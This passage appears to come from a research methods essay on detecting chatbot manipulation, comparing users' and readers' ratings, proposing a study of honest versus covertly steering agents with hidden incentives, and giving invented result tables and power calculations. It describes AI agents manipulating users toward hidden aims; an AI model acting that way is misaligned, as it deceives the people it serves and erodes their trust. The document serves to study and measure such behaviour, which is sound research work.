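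A direct test would vary an agent's friendliness while keeping its tactics the same. If users' liking for the agent explains the disagreement, friendliness should lower users' ratings of manipulation more than readers' ratings, because the agent isn't being friendly to the readers.

### Judging different things

Users and outside coders may disagree because coders mark tactics, while users judge whether the chatbot treated them fairly. Isaac and Grayson found that thinking about a tactic can even increase a user's trust.

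In the researchers' surveys, offers to match competitors' prices and give refunds were among the most trusted tactics, and "limited time" sales were among the least, according to Kellogg Insight. In one experiment, people saw an advertisement for headphones after thinking about either why a company might choose a particular advertising approach or what they wanted from a pair of headphones. Those who had thought about the company's approach liked the advertisement more than the others did when it quoted good reviews from industry experts, but not when it used paid actors to give testimonials.

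This matters for transcript codes because *The Hidden Puppet Master* lists appeals to authority among manipulative tactics. Suppose a chatbot truthfully tells Dana that an independent safety institute recommends newer airbags. A coder might mark this as manipulative, while Dana, after thinking about it, trusts the advice more because it has a source. Being less busy would then make her disagree more with the coder, whereas Campbell and Kirmani's account predicts she would disagree less.

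Full attention can also make people more forgiving of a motive. *Sales and sincerity* (2008) studied marketing in which companies reward customers for recommending products. Disclosing the financial motive improved people's opinion of the recommender, but only when they could give the conversation their full attention.

Ordinary people and theorists may also define manipulation differently. Muir, Dewdney and colleagues (2025), in *Social Influence across conversational contexts*, asked 164 people in the UK about 42 conversational techniques. The techniques that participants saw as manipulative or coercive tended to be harmful and overt, while those they saw as persuasive were mild and covert. The researchers had predicted that manipulation would seem more covert, as many philosophical definitions imply. A coder who uses such a definition might label friendliness that hides an aim as manipulation,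 when most users would call it persuasion. Participants also differed widely, so a single codebook would fit some users better than others.

The two judgements can't be entirely separate, though, because readers rated the companion apps' coded farewells as more manipulative than a neutral one. To see how far they differ, researchers could ask the same readers to mark tactics in a transcript and answer the users' questionnaire about it. If readers mark several tactics and still call the agent fair, users and coders may disagree because they were asked different questions rather than because they are different people.

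### When users are the better judges

Users and outside coders may disagree because users know their own aims and weaknesses. If Dana had put off replacing her car for two years and wanted someone to push her, she might welcome urging from a chatbot that a coder might label as pressure. If her sister had been hurt in a crash, a remark about old airbags could affect Dana more than a coder would guess. If Dana had used the chatbot for a long time, it might have a record of the crash from an earlier conversation that the coder never sees.

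Some tactics are hard to recognise without such knowledge. The students who coded dialogues for *SELF-PERCEPT* found anger and shaming fairly easy to identify, but struggled with accusation, denial and feigned innocence. A denial is manipulative only if the speaker is denying something true, and a coder often can't tell whether that is the case. If a chatbot denied having recommended a dealer last week, Dana would know whether it had.

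Users can also test an agent by asking it questions. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) provides a partial analogy from Turing tests, in which people try to work out whether they are talking to a human or a machine. The questioners were right 64.8% of the time. Then 109 students each read 50 transcripts, drawn from a set of 500 of these conversations. The students were right 48.6% of the time, and their verdicts matched the questioners' in 55% of cases.

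The students came from a different population, which may explain some of the gap. A more serious problem with the analogy is that people in a Turing test are trying to identify the machine, while Dana is trying to decide about a car. She could ask the chatbot who pays for it, but she would have to think of asking. Users may also be slower than other people to notice that someone is exploiting their weakness, even one they know they have.

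Researchers could test whether users and outside coders disagree because users know things the coders don't. Before the conversation, users would write down what they want from it and what might sway them unfairly. Half of the coders would see these notes. If the notes brought coders' ratings closer to users' ratings, the coders without notes were missing something that users knew.

### A study that could separate the explanations

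Researchers could randomly assign 800 people to an honest agent or a steering one, both using the same model and covering the same topics. The steering should range from blatant to subtle. Half of the steering agent's hidden incentives could be harmful and half beneficial, as in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. Coders who mark concealment should score both kinds the same, but users who judge whether they were treated fairly may forgive the beneficial kind.

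After the conversation, and before any debriefing, users would answer six questions about manipulation adapted from Campbell's scale and say how much they liked the agent. Some of the statements that Akbulut and colleagues used would help with the latter, such as "I enjoyed my conversation with the AI chatbot." Readers of the transcripts would answer the same questions, with "the user" in place of "me". Trained coders who knew nothing about the agents' instructions would separately mark the tactics.

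The researchers would randomly assign readers to one of three groups. The first would read while doing arithmetic, the second would read without distraction, and the third would be told before reading that the agent had a hidden incentive. This would be false for the honest agent, and the researchers would correct it afterwards. The table gives invented results.

| Who rated the conversation | Honest agent: average manipulation rating (1–7) | Steering agent: average manipulation rating (1–7) |
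|---|---|---|
| Users | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Readers doing arithmetic | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Undistracted readers | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| Readers told of a hidden incentive | 3.0 | 4.6 |

Users rated the steering agent 1.6 points lower than readers who knew of its incentive did. Undistracted readers who didn't know of the incentive averaged 3.8, which is 0.8 points below those who did, so this information accounts for half the gap. It also raised ratings of the honest agent by 0.8 points, so it made readers more suspicious without helping them tell the agents apart. Doing arithmetic lowered readers' ratings of the steering agent by 0.6 points, so being busy could account for most of the rest. Liking, private knowledge and other differences between taking part and reading would then explain only the remaining 0.2 points.

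Arithmetic is a crude substitute for conversation, and a harder or easier task would change these shares. Averages also can't show whether users and readers pick out the same conversations. Checking that requires correlations and more than one kind of question.

### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

Suppose users' and readers' manipulation ratings correlate at .30 across conversations with the same agent. Both groups might be recognising the same manipulation, or they might just dislike the same replies. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to tell such possibilities apart. Researchers measure at least two qualities, called traits, by at least two methods, and put all the correlations in one table, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix.

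In this invented example, the traits are manipulation and dislike of the agent, and the methods are asking users and asking readers. The numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

| | User: manipulation | User: dislike | Reader: manipulation | Reader: dislike |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User: manipulation | (.88) | | | |
| User: dislike | .60 | (.85) | | |
| Reader: manipulation | .30 | .20 | (.82) | |
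| Reader: dislike | .18 | .35 | .55 | (.80) |

The correlation of .30 between users' and readers' manipulation ratings is the evidence for convergent validity. As it should be, it is higher than the correlations between one person's manipulation rating and the other's dislike rating (.20 and .18). If dislike alone connected the two manipulation ratings, their correlation would be about .60 × .35 × .55, or .12. Allowing for random error in the dislike ratings raises that to about .17. Users and readers therefore seem to agree about something more specific than whether the agent was unpleasant.

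The .60 is less encouraging, because users' manipulation ratings are more closely related to whether they disliked the agent than to how manipulative a reader found it. Some of that relationship may be legitimate, since people dislike being manipulated. But a company that used these ratings to find its most manipulative conversations would also find many that were merely annoying.

If the .30 correlation had been .12, shared dislike could have explained all of the agreement. A researcher who had asked only about manipulation would have reported a weak positive correlation without being able to tell that shared dislike could explain it.

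### How many conversations

The number of conversations needed to detect a correlation *r* is roughly

*n* = (2.80 / artanh *r*)² + 3.

The 2.80 corresponds to an 80% chance (80% power) of a statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. The artanh function converts correlations to a scale where their random error is about the same size whatever their value. The formula gives 194 conversations for a correlation of .20 and 783 for .10, so halving the correlation roughly quadruples the number needed.

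Random error in the ratings and codes could easily shrink a sizeable true correlation to between .10 and .20, which a study of 100 conversations would often miss. With the 800 conversations proposed here, researchers could detect a correlation as small as .10 if they removed the difference between the agents' averages and then analysed everyone together. With only the 400 users of the steering agent, they could detect one as small as about .14.

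Comparing two correlations takes more data than detecting one. A researcher would need about 580 conversations to show that the .30 in the matrix is really higher than the .20 below "User: dislike".

Extra readers of the same transcript don't count towards these numbers. With three readers from each of the three groups for every transcript, 800 conversations would need 7,200 readings, or 720 people reading ten each. To save money, researchers could give the distracted and informed groups only a random quarter of the transcripts, because comparing averages takes fewer conversations.

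### Does asking about manipulation create suspicion?

A user may not wonder whether a chatbot was manipulative until she fills out a questionnaire about it. She might then look back over the conversation and see a remark she hadn't questioned at the time as a tactic. Her answer would be sincere, but it would describe a perception that the questionnaire helped create.

The wording probably affects how much this happens. Isaac and Grayson (2020), in *Priming Skepticism*, ran three experiments with over 2,500 people to compare two kinds of prompt to think about persuasion. One-sided prompts drew attention only to marketers' bad motives, while balanced prompts also covered good ones. The two could produce different levels of scepticism, so some of the distrust in earlier research may have come from the researchers' prompts.

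The single statement "My conversation partner tried to manipulate me" is one-sided because it mentions only manipulation. The question in *The Hidden Puppet Master* is even more one-sided, because it tells users that their partner might have had a hidden incentive. Campbell's six items are more balanced, since four of them let people say something favourable.

Asking users about manipulation may make them more suspicious, so their answers can't show how suspicious they would have been otherwise. Researchers could instead test whether the questions change what users do. In the proposed study, each user could decide whether to act on the agent's advice, with a small sum of money at stake. Half would decide before answering the questions about manipulation and half afterwards. If users who answered the questions first followed the advice less often, the questions must have made them warier.

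As with warnings, results from the honest agent's users would show whether the questions helped people recognise steering or only made them more suspicious. If users chose how much money to risk on the advice, a study with 200 users for each combination of agent and order could detect a change in that amount of about 0.28 standard deviations among either agent's users.

Question order can also influence the answers. Geuens and De Pelsmacker warn that people may take their earlier answers into account when they give later ones. A user who has just said she enjoyed the conversation may hesitate to call it manipulative. An open question about what the agent was trying to achieve doesn't suggest an answer, so it should come before any ratings. Researchers could then randomise whether users rate liking or manipulation first.

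Some participants will arrive suspicious because of earlier studies. Online panels often reuse the same people, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* found that participants trusted AI less after its debriefing, an effect that may last until their next experiment. Researchers should ask participants at the end whether an earlier study deceived them about a chatbot, and check whether those who say yes rated the honest agent as more manipulative than other participants did.
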